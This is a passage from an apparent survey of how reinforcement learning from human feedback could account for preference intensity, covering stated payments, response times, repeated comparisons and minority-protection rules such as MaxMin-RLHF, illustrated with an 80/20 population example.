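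Grades have brought modest gains on benchmarks. On RewardBench, which tests only whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, Wang and colleagues got 91.5% with the ordinary loss, 91.5% with a margin and 92.7% with the scaled loss. These results can't show whether a model has learned how much better the preferred response is. Meta dropped the margin in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) because it helped less as the data grew, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the size of a preference has not become standard practice.

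### Scores for single responses

Raters can also score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and developers can train a model to predict the scores by least squares. Wang and colleagues trained a model this way that scored 93.0% on RewardBench. Regression estimates the average score, so it adds up how strongly different raters feel, assuming that a point means the same to each of them.

Forced grades inflate slight preferences, but scores tend to erase them. When two responses in Wang and colleagues' data had the same helpfulness score, annotators who compared them directly consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. On a five-point scale, each step covers a quarter of the range from 0 to 1, so the majority in the 80/20 population would probably give M and N the same score, and N would win.

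Rounding can also produce the wrong winner. If the majority's utilities were 0.12 for M and 0 for N, and the minority's were 0 for M and 0.25 for N, M would have the higher average utility, 0.096 against 0.05. But only the minority's preference would be large enough to change a score, so N would win.

### Strengths that no rater supplied

Some methods use the size of a preference without asking anyone for it. ODPO adds an offset to direct preference optimization (DPO), so that stronger preferences must produce wider gaps between the two responses. REBEL trains a model to match differences in reward. Whitfill and Slocum point out that both methods take preference strengths from a reward model fitted to binary choices. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human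 annotation.

These methods may improve training, but they add no information about intensity. If raters always choose the response they prefer, the fitted reward for the 80/20 population is the same whether the minority is intense or mild, and so is any offset calculated from it. If raters choose less consistently, the reward reflects intensity only as far as it affected the votes, and the offset can't add to that.

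### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater, a preference they would pay $5 to satisfy is five times as strong as one they would pay $1 to satisfy.

Their case for collecting such amounts rests on the theorem that no algorithm using only binary choices can always find the most preferred model. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model answers one of the prompts better. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their binary labels are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

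The conflict in this proof is between prompts, and it would remain if one person labelled everything. Whitfill and Slocum state that they are optimizing a single preference, the developer's, and not combining different people's. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how to weigh the low-income students in the Pell Grant example against everyone else.

To use the amounts, they fit the reward by minimizing

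(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²,

where w is what the rater would pay to get y′ instead of y. They prove that, with enough data on every pair, maximising this reward yields the developer's most preferred model among those that training can reach. They also apply the squared error directly to the language model, in a version of DPO that they call CDPO.

The public dataset CardinalPrefs contains the amounts that five labellers gave for more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and LM Arena. The labellers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. On held-out pairs, training on amounts cut the squared error in predicting stated strength by 55.92%, compared with training on choices alone. Part of that improvement may come from learning the scale of the amounts, because ordinary DPO's training data doesn't include the units the labellers used.

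Whitfill and Slocum then ran three experiments to see whether the amounts led to better models.

In the first test, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods chose differently in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These last two percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as right when the labeller is indifferent. This is the paper's most direct evidence that stated amounts help, since the same people gave both the amounts and the overall preferences.

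The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of human raters. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But CDPO received exact reward differences from the same model that later scored the results, whereas human answers would contain errors.

For the third experiment, they trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the human data. The results depended on how they weighted the test cases:

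| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

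CDPO got about as many pairs right as DPO overall, but it got more of the pairs that labellers or the AI judge considered important right. The tradeoff was worse results on style. CDPO's win rate on Arena-Hard was about 55% higher than DPO's in relative terms, though both models still lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten.

All of this concerns strength of preference as a guide to quality. In one example with a high stated payment, the rejected answer to a question about data structures is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error that anyone would reject. Five labellers judging general quality can tell a developer that such a failure matters more than a slightly informal tone, but they can't tell the developer that some users need an answer far more than others do.

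Adding up payments across people raises a further problem, because what people would pay depends on what they can afford. In the Pell Grant case, the people with the most at stake also have the least money. Suppose 80 high-income customers would each pay $1 for M, which they value at 0.05, while 20 low-income students value N at 1. If a dollar were worth the same to everyone, each student would pay $20, and N would win by $400 to $80. If a dollar is worth six times as much to the students, each would pay about $3.33, and M would win by $80 to $67. M wins whenever a dollar is worth more than five times as much to the students as to the customers.

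Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's stated payments by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also any real difference in how much labellers care overall. The payments were also hypothetical. A figure caption describes a fixed total budget, but according to the text, labellers simply stated amounts, and Whitfill and Slocum leave budgets to future work.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

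The stability of raters' reports matters more when developers add up scores than when they count votes. An arbitrary answer adds only one vote to a count, but it can add as much to a total score as the most strongly felt answer in the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. In PRISM, they compared scores the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of 683 comparisons, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

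They classified 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference in 25 cases. In another 14, the person seemed to have applied different standards each time. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, and most repeated scores in PRISM were fairly close.

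Wording affected some harmfulness ratings in PluriHarms. Among pairs of ratings for requests that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 71% were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0. A developer who treated score differences as strength of preference would conclude that this person had the strongest possible preference between two versions of the same request.

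The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't simply screen for reliable raters in advance.

The CardinalPrefs checks don't settle whether payments are steadier. Whitfill and Slocum examined the distribution of amounts, looked at examples and tested how well a model could predict the amounts, but none of these checks involved asking the same person the same question twice.

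### How often would strength overturn a majority?

If many people rated the same two responses, it would be easy to check whether the response most of them prefer also has the higher average rating. The studies of PRISM, PluriHarms and the datasets below don't report how often the majority's choice has the lower average.

PRISM is poorly suited to the count because people mostly scored answers to their own prompts, so few pairs have enough raters to form a majority. PluriHarms is better suited. For example, if 60 raters gave a request a harm score of 40 and another 40 raters gave it 100, most would have placed it below the midpoint, but the average would be 64. The reversed verdicts on harm that Ghafouri and colleagues reported aren't evidence on this question, because they came from removing inconsistent raters, not from weighing how much anyone cared.

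Coffee ratings give a rough idea of how much welfare is lost when intensity is ignored. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took the scores that 3,369 people gave to four coffees and treated them as utilities. They simulated comparisons in which everyone picked the coffee they had scored higher, then trained an NLHF policy on the results. The policy's distortion for the whole population was only 1.005, so ignoring intensity barely reduced average welfare.

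Learning from the population's votes gave the worst-off of six overlapping groups an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 if all four coffees had been served equally often. Respondents aged 45 or over, women and people with less coffee expertise tended to lose as the policy moved further from an even mix. But a group can lose because its tastes differ from the majority's, even if they are no stronger, and the researchers chose some of the groups partly because of that difference.

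The low population figure is also weak evidence about higher stakes, because few people need a particular coffee the way a student may need financial aid. The experiment kept both the policy and the benchmark close to an even mix, so no coffee could make up more than about 73% of the output. It also assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, and that a step is worth the same to everyone.

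Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. They found that a rule using only which option people prefer, and not how strongly, lost a limited share of the best achievable welfare in all four. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in the strength of their preferences rather than in which option they preferred, so there were few outcomes an intense minority could have changed.

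However, they used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each person's utilities from their binary choices, so someone who answers trolley problems very consistently appears to care a great deal. The estimates could therefore miss an intense minority in these data.

### Why raters would exaggerate

Raters have a reason to overstate how strongly they care when their answers affect what people get. If a developer added up reports in the 80/20 population and each majority member raised their report from 0.05 to 0.3, M would win by 24 to 20. Each majority member would gain 0.05, but average utility would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. If the scale has a maximum and everyone reports it, M wins by 80 to 20, the same as the original head count.

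Hired labellers have little to gain from exaggerating how strongly they care, because few of them will depend on the model they are rating. The danger of exaggeration is greater when developers learn from users, or when an organised group can supply many of the ratings.

Charging people the amounts they state would discourage exaggeration but encourage understatement, because everyone shares the resulting model and each person would do better to let others pay for it. It would also bring back the problem of unequal wealth.

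### Budgets and quadratic voting

An alternative to charging money is to give every rater the same number of points to spread over many pairs. Overstating one preference then means giving up influence on others. But if every point adds the same influence, a rater does best by putting all their points on the pair they care about most, and the points no longer show how strong their preferences are relative to each other.

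Quadratic voting fixes this by requiring more points for each additional vote on a pair. One vote takes one point, two take four, and v votes take v². If every vote shifts the model's answer by the same small amount, each vote is worth an amount proportional to the rater's gap g. After v votes, the next one takes about 2v points. The rater gets the most from the budget when g / (2v) is equal on every pair, so the number of votes is proportional to g. Someone with 100 points and gaps of 0.4 and 0.3 on two pairs would cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, using 64 and 36 points.

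Developers could average the votes for each pair and use the result as w in Whitfill and Slocum's squared error. The votes would show how one person's concerns compare with each other, but not how much that person has at stake overall, because everyone has the same budget. If M against N were the only question in the 80/20 population, everyone would cast 10 votes on it and M would win by 800 to 200.

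Under quadratic voting, N can win only if the majority has other uses for its points. It isn't enough that the majority cares less about this pair than the minority does. Suppose minority members spend all their points on this pair while majority members spread theirs evenly over k pairs. Each majority member then casts 10/√k votes for M, and N wins once k exceeds 16.

Raters can also gain by trading. If two raters each spend 100 points on their own favourite issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If they agree to split their points evenly between the two issues, each issue gets about 14.

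### What strategyproof rules give up

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this property, along with a looser version in which misreporting can bring only a small gain. Its method, as Wojtowicz and colleagues describe it, estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. A single rater can't move the median far, whether they are exaggerating or really do have a great deal at stake. In the 80/20 population, the median gap is 0.05 in favour of M, whatever the minority reports.

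Wojtowicz and colleagues prevent exaggeration by reducing each report to a vote for one side of each question. One of their rules, random dictatorship, answers every question as a randomly drawn person would. In the 80/20 population, its average utility is 0.072, compared with 0.12 for a coin flip between M and N. They prove that the rule's worst-case loss has no limit, and that the worst cases occur when a small group cares strongly and almost everyone else weakly disagrees.

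Their analysis also shows what information about strength of preference a strategyproof rule can use. Assuming that each person's utility is linear in features of the response, they prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. Each rater has a set of possible outcomes that their own report can't enlarge, and the rule picks the one they like best.

Quadratic voting with a fixed budget has this form if each vote always moves the output by the same amount, so it can be strategyproof while still reflecting how much a person cares about one pair relative to another. A drawback is that the model responds weakly even when everyone agrees. If all raters cared equally about the same 100 pairs, each answer would move only a tenth as far as it would if they all used their whole budget on that one pair.

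Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten doesn't change which item on a menu they like best. So, apart from ties, no strategyproof rule of this kind can respond to how much a person has at stake overall. When M and N are the only options, such a rule can use only the direction of each preference.

### Binary feedback can be gamed too

Defenders of asking raters how strongly they care can reply that raters can also gain by lying in binary votes. In the three-response example where everyone prefers B to C, the majority can make its favourite, A, win under Bradley–Terry training by pretending to prefer C to B.

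This seems to contradict a result by Wojtowicz and colleagues, who prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in their model if labellers choose with certainty. But they assume that the trained model faces the same mix of two-way choices as the labellers did, and that it picks each side about as often as the reward model predicts. Under those assumptions, a false vote for C over B makes the model more likely to choose C over B, which hurts the labeller who lied. In the three-response example, the model always gives the response with the highest score, so the labellers who lied never get C.

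Raters can therefore manipulate binary feedback when developers optimize hard for the top score, but each false answer changes only one vote. If developers instead add up reports on a scale with no maximum, a single majority member in the 80/20 population could make M win by reporting 17 instead of 0.05.

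## Can intensity be inferred from response times or extra comparisons?

Raters can exaggerate when asked how strongly they care, and some give different answers to the same question. Developers could instead record how long each rater takes to choose, or collect more choices from the same person. Either kind of data can in principle distinguish an intense minority from a mild one. But every method for doing this relies on assumptions about raters, and some of those assumptions rule out the kind of conflict found in the 80/20 population.

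### How the drift-diffusion model links speed to strength

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and after time t equals

v × t + random noise.

The drift v is the person's utility gap between the two responses. They pick the first response when the evidence reaches an upper boundary b, and the second when it reaches −b. When the gap is large, the evidence reaches a boundary quickly. The average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. This is about b/v for someone with a clear preference and b² for someone who is indifferent.

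If we ignore response times, the chance of picking the first response is σ(2bv). This is the logistic rule from earlier sections, with choice sharpness β = 2b. The model predicts the same votes as Bradley–Terry, but also how long each vote takes.

The times matter most when votes say least about intensity. At β = 100, the boundary is 50, and the two versions of the 80/20 population look like this, in arbitrary units of time:

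| | Intense minority | Mild minority |
|---|---|---|
| M's share of votes | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Average time, majority member | 987 | 987 |
| Average time, minority member | 50 | 987 |

The vote shares are almost identical, but the intense minority decides about 20 times as fast as the majority.

### Weighting each vote by its speed

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan use this difference to estimate the average utility gap. They count each vote for M as +1 and each vote for N as −1, multiply each vote by a weight w(t) that depends on its response time, and average the results.

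The weight has to make each rater's expected contribution equal their gap v. In the drift-diffusion model, a given person takes just as long on average to pick the response they like less as to pick their favourite. Their vote and their time are independent, so

expected contribution = expected vote × expected weight = tanh(bv) × expected weight.

An ordinary vote count averages tanh(bv), where v is a rater's utility gap, and this flattens as preferences get stronger. Echenique and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by a function of its response time. They derive the only smooth function whose expected value is v / tanh(bv), so the weighted vote has an expected value of exactly v. Because this holds for each rater, the expected average of the weighted votes is the crowd's average utility gap for any mixture of raters, and one vote per anonymous person is enough to estimate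 it.

The weight is close to b/t − 1/b for quick answers and falls rapidly towards zero for slow ones. If b is 1, the weight is 3 for an answer after 0.25 units of time, about 1 after 0.5, and about 0.004 after 2.

In the 80/20 population, each majority member then contributes 0.05 on average and each intense minority member contributes 1. Among 100 people, N wins by 20 to 4. If the minority is mild, M wins by 4 to 1. Developers would get the same totals from perfectly honest reports of intensity. With enough data, the worst-case loss of average utility disappears, whereas at β = 100 a method that uses only one vote per rater can reduce average utility by a factor of 50.

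Developers don't know the boundary distance b, so they must estimate it from the response times. Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λt) over all votes, for a large number λ. This average depends almost entirely on the fastest answers, which become rarer as the boundary moves further away. For large λ it behaves like e^(−b√(2λ)) whatever the raters' preferences, so taking its negative logarithm and dividing by √(2λ) gives approximately b. Comparing the results for λ and 4λ removes most of the remaining bias. The estimate still converges slowly, because the proof allows λ to grow only slowly as votes accumulate.

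The researchers first tested the method on simulated raters with a boundary of 1.25 and a wide spread of preferences. As they added votes, the response-time method's error kept falling, while the error of a choice-only method levelled off, even though they gave that method the true boundary. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulated raters followed the same model that the method assumes.

They also used data from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. After some exclusions, the data contained 13,793 choices by 98 people. After fitting preferences to each person's choices and averaging the results, they checked how well each method recovered the direction of that average from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994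 without them. Using response times therefore reduced the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6 degrees.

The improvement is real, but the error was already small, and the result is weak evidence about intensity. The target came from choices alone, so people who chose more consistently had more influence on it, whether they cared more or were just more careful. The task also involved little reading, since each option was only an amount and a date.

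### Careful raters, slow readers and stray clicks

The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary, meaning they need the same amount of evidence before they decide. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that a single vote is not enough to learn a rater's boundary, and they prove that their estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population.

This can reverse the result. Suppose the minority in the 80/20 population cares as mildly as the majority, but the majority's boundary is 100 and the minority's is 50, so majority members take about twice as long to decide. The estimated boundary is 50, so minority members correctly contribute 0.05 each on average, but majority members contribute about 0.012. Among 100 people, N wins by 1.00 to 0.96, although M has four times N's average utility.

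Careful raters seem to care more than they do when developers count votes, and less than they do when developers weight votes by speed. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people using the same annotation interface. That would help only if caution varied little within each group.

Reading time is probably a bigger problem for language models. At about 250 words a minute, two 300-word responses take more than two minutes to read, while the decision may take seconds. If everyone needs the same extra time, a version of the method that compares three values of λ can estimate the delay and subtract it, but this doesn't solve the problem of delays that vary between people. The researchers suggest treating the difficulty of comparing long responses as another feature that affects the drift, but a fast reader, or someone who skips the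 second half of each response, would still appear to have a strong preference.

Distraction and fatigue cause opposite errors. A rater who takes a phone call before answering gets a weight near zero, because slower answers count for less. A tired rater who settles for less evidence answers faster, so their vote counts for more even though it is less reliable. Stray clicks are worse, because the weight has no upper limit. With a boundary of 1, a click after 0.05 units of time gets a weight of 19, and very fast clicks also distort the estimate of the boundary. Raters who knew about the weighting could exaggerate the strength of their preferences by answering at once.

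### Comparing each rater only with themselves

*ResponseRank* avoids some of these problems by using only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. If an annotator answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the method trains the reward model to give the first the largest score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and the last the smallest. It adds an artificial item with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, which pushes the model to score every chosen response above the rejected one. When comparisons are grouped by annotator, someone who is slow at everything doesn't distort the results, because the method never compares their times with anyone else's.

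The researchers simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. Their method needed 61–83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry training on the full dataset, and it estimated the sizes of utility differences more accurately. A method that converted raw times directly into utility gaps did worse than ignoring the times.

Response times did not help on MultiPref, the only dataset of language model responses the researchers tested, even when they compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times and grouped comparisons by length. They suspect that the recorded times were too long because annotators also rated the strength of their preferences, judged several categories and wrote justifications. In a few simulated control tasks, using the true difference in performance as the signal of preference strength generally produced agents that performed better, though the improvement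 was often smaller than the margin of error.

Comparing raters only with themselves also removes the information needed to tell whether the minority in the 80/20 population is intense or mild. If each person makes one comparison, every ranking contains a single item, and the researchers prove that their method then reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training, which favours M in both cases. With many comparisons per person, the method can learn that the Pell Grant matters more to a student than tone does, but not that it matters more to the student than to anyone else.

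### Asking the same people again

Asking someone to compare the same pair repeatedly can reveal more about the strength of their preference than a single vote. If choices follow the logistic rule and someone picks M over N with probability p, the gap between their utilities for M and N is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. Aiyer and Shao study how many times each person must compare the same pair before developers can rank responses by average utility.

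One of their methods gives a person who picks M w times and N the other d − w times an estimated gap of

[(1 + ½ + … + 1/w) − (1 + ½ + … + 1/(d − w))] / β.

The error averaged over many people shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that developers want to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

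The rate assumes a fixed, known β, and many more comparisons are needed when choices are sharp. At β = 20, M wins 58.5% of single votes in the 80/20 population, although N is better. Minority members pick N practically every time. After 31 comparisons per person, each minority member has an estimated gap of 0.201, so the 20 of them total 4.02, just above the majority's 80 × 0.05 = 4. With 30 comparisons per person, M would still win.

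Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person on average, though it occasionally needed many more. All these methods assume that each answer is independent of the last. Someone who has just chosen between two responses will probably remember the choice, so developers would learn less from repeating a comparison with real people.

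Shirali and colleagues need only two answers from each rater. They start from direct preference optimization, which treats a crowd as if it voted like one person with the crowd's average utility gap. At β = 5, this predicts 31% of the votes for M in the 80/20 population, but M actually gets 45%. With pairs of answers from the same people, they can estimate how much the gaps vary, and correcting for that variance raises the prediction to 49%. The correction is an approximation for moderate differences between raters, and at β = 20 it predicts 126% of the votes for M, which is impossible.

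With more information, they can find the average exactly. Suppose a panel contains one person of each type, and all types are equally common. When choices follow Bradley–Terry,

chance that all pick M / chance that all pick N = e^(β × sum of their gaps).

Unanimous panels therefore favour the response with the higher average utility. For the 80/20 population, a panel has four majority members and one minority member. At β = 20, when the minority is intense, only about 0.5% of panels are unanimous, but almost all of those choose N. When the minority is mild, about 8% of panels are unanimous, and they choose M twenty times as often as N.

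The drawback is that developers have to discard every panel whose raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any method that learns from these disagreements must either train the policy indirectly or give up the guarantee of reaching the best policy given enough data.

A test of the unanimous-panel method on Llama-3-8B used three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained policies. The dataset was built by redrawing the simulated raters' choices for each pair until all three agreed, so the test leaves out most of what is lost by discarding disagreements.

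A practical alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every comparison, but developers need to know each person's type and must train and store more models. If some types choose more carefully than others, this method also treats their consistency as intensity.

### Asking about other things

Questions about other subjects can also show how much someone cares about M and N. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by numerical features and each rater by the weights they place on those features. A rater's utility for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. If developers can ask about pairs that differ in any possible mixture of features, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the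 highest average utility, even when raters always pick the response they prefer.

This is consistent with the earlier result that such votes can't reveal average utility, because Ge and colleagues add the assumption that every rater's list of weights has the same geometric length. Everyone therefore has the same total amount of preference to distribute.

Suppose each majority member puts a weight of 0.05 on getting M over N and almost all the rest on whether answers are concise, while each minority member cares only about getting N. When two answers differ in both respects, majority members usually choose the concise one and minority members choose the one closer to N. With enough different pairs, we can use these choices to correctly estimate the average gap between M and N as −0.16. If minority members had only a mild preference for N, they would also have to care about something else,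 which would affect their choices.

The assumption has the same effect as giving everyone an equal budget in quadratic voting. It rules out people who care little about anything the model might say. If the majority were like that, their slight preference for M would look as strong as the minority's need for N.

Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, including how unequally people benefit. A single question about whether a rater *strongly* prefers one response can do the same, provided "strongly" means the same utility gap for everyone.

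One ordinary comparison per rater can't reveal differences in intensity, because an evenly divided vote may come from indifferent people or from two bitterly opposed groups. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reach the same conclusion for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and whose utilities are linear in features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes their argument for ternary feedback, which involves three responses instead of two. A ranking of three responses contains several comparisons by one person, so it shows which preferences go together. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the related question of whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between raters, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both.

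Raters could also pick the best of three responses. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each response and correlations between them. They prove that infinitely many such populations would produce the same pairwise votes. For example, if all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. Best-of-three choices identify both the averages and the correlations, except for a common scale and any amount that a person adds to the utility of every response.

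The bell-curve assumption rules out a mild majority that outvotes an intense minority. If people's utility gaps between two responses follow a bell curve, the median gap equals the average gap, so the response that most people prefer always has the higher average utility. In the 80/20 population, the gaps cluster at 0.05 and −1. Fitting a bell curve to this population's choices would make M look better than N on average. Best-of-three choices may help a model predict what an individual will like, but this theorem gives no reason to expect them to reveal an intense minority.

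### What current datasets record

Echenique and colleagues report that standard datasets for aligning language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would take little extra work. MultiPref is an exception, and it also identifies its 227 annotators and records whether each preference was slight or clear.

Ge and colleagues note that developers typically don't keep annotator identifiers, which rules out every method here that needs two or more answers from one rater. LM Arena has too few votes per user for most of these methods. Some projects ask raters to rank several responses, but according to Halpern and colleagues, developers often split those rankings into separate pairs before training.

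## Can minorities be protected without measuring intensity?

Developers rarely record response times or several choices by the same person, so they usually can't infer how much anyone cares. They could still protect minorities by guaranteeing every group something, no matter how much the group has at stake. Researchers have proposed maximising the reward of the worst-off group, giving groups influence in proportion to their size, and serving different groups different policies. Others model the disagreement among raters without dividing them into groups.

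The table applies the first three proposals to the 80/20 population, assuming that developers know each person's group. The worst-off row also assumes that they know everyone's true utilities.

| Policy | M's share of answers, intense minority | Average utility | M's share of answers, mild minority | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single response | 0% | 0.200 | 100% | 0.040 |
| NLHF | 100% | 0.040 | 100% | 0.040 |
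| Maximise the worst-off group's utility | 95.2% | 0.048 | 50% | 0.025 |
| Influence in proportion to size | 80% | 0.072 | 80% | 0.034 |
| Give each group its favourite | 80% | 0.240 | 80% | 0.050 |

Giving each group its favourite beats every shared policy in both populations. This approach needs no information about intensity because no group has to compromise. The two protective rules that keep a shared policy help an intense minority only a little, and both lower average utility when the minority is mild.

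### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward for each group and train one policy to maximise

(lowest average reward of any group under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy towards what that group likes.

Suppose the policy gives M with probability p in the 80/20 population. Each majority member then gets 0.05p and each minority member gets 1 − p. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/1.05, or about 95.2%. Majority members get at most 0.05 from either response, so they count as the worse-off group unless the policy gives M nearly every time.

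If N were worth only 0.05 to the minority, the same rule would give N half the time. So the minority gets N less often when N matters more to it. The rule compares how well off people are, not how much each would gain or lose.

The calculation also relies on utility levels, which votes don't reveal. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley–Terry scores leaves every predicted choice the same. The zero point of each group's reward is therefore arbitrary, but it decides which group looks worst off. These are the results for the intense minority under three conventions:

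| Response or policy that scores zero for each group | Chance of M | Average utility, original scale |
|---|---|---|
| The response it likes less | 95.2% | 0.048 |
| A starting model that gives M and N equally often | 50% | 0.120 |
| The response it likes more | 4.8% | 0.192 |

Under the second convention, any change from the starting model makes one group worse off, so training changes nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the learned rewards directly, so incidental details of training determine which convention applies.

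The scale of the rewards can be arbitrary too. If everyone always picks their favourite, each group votes unanimously, and the best-fitting reward gap has no upper limit for either group. If a cap gave both groups the same gap, the rule would choose M half the time, whether the minority was intense or mild.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small early language model, with 80% of simulated raters preferring positive film reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while their method produced positive, short ones. But neither group cared much about what the other wanted, so a single response could satisfy both, which isn't possible with M and N.

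In a larger test on the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results. When one group had ten times as many raters as another with different preferences, the RLHF model beat the original model 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. The max-min model beat the original 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

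To use the method, developers need to know or infer each rater's group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each model to its raters, and repeating both steps. This sorted 60 simulated users correctly by the fourth round, though the two groups were the same size and the researchers had set the number of groups in advance. Developers also need several comparisons from each identified rater, because a single anonymous vote doesn't show which preferences go together.

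Training can also be difficult. *MPO* (2025) describes it as unstable and compute-intensive because it involves several reward models and competing aims. *APPA* (2026) warns that using only the worst-off group's reward discards information about everyone else and can stall training once that group improves. It instead gives every group some weight and raises the weight of groups that have done badly so far.

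*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) mainly studies Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities together and is different from NLHF. In the 80/20 population, maximizing Nash welfare gives M half the time if each group counts once, and 80% of the time if each person counts once. Multiplying a group's utilities by 20 changes neither figure, so Nash welfare doesn't need a common scale, though it still needs a zero point.

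### Avoiding responses that some people may hate

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, looks for disagreement without identifying anyone. It learns a distribution of scores for each response, to represent how much its value varies with whatever the data leave out. In one version, each response has an average μ and a spread σ, and training fits

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

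where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Another version estimates a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

Developers can use the spread of each response's reward distribution to find which responses need a closer look. They can also train the policy on a low percentile of each distribution, which penalises responses that some people may strongly dislike.

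Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels for which was which. The text of the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The method thus detected that the combined data mixed different standards.

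Another test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging answers by the first percentile of the scores predicted by the version with fixed score levels reduced this to 13%, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

This approach would not help the 80/20 population, even if it used the true utilities. M is worth nothing to 20% of people and N is worth nothing to 80%, so the first-percentile utility is zero for both. The approach works better when one response is acceptable to everyone and the other is terrible for a few.

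Learning the spreads from votes adds another problem, because the model draws the two responses' scores independently, as if different people had rated them. With the true distributions for the intense minority, it would predict that M wins 72% of comparisons, but M actually wins 80%. It would predict exactly 80% with the distributions for the mild minority, so fitting it to the votes could make an intense minority look mild.

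### Influence in proportion to size

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response's probability to reflect how many people like it best. They set four requirements, or axioms:

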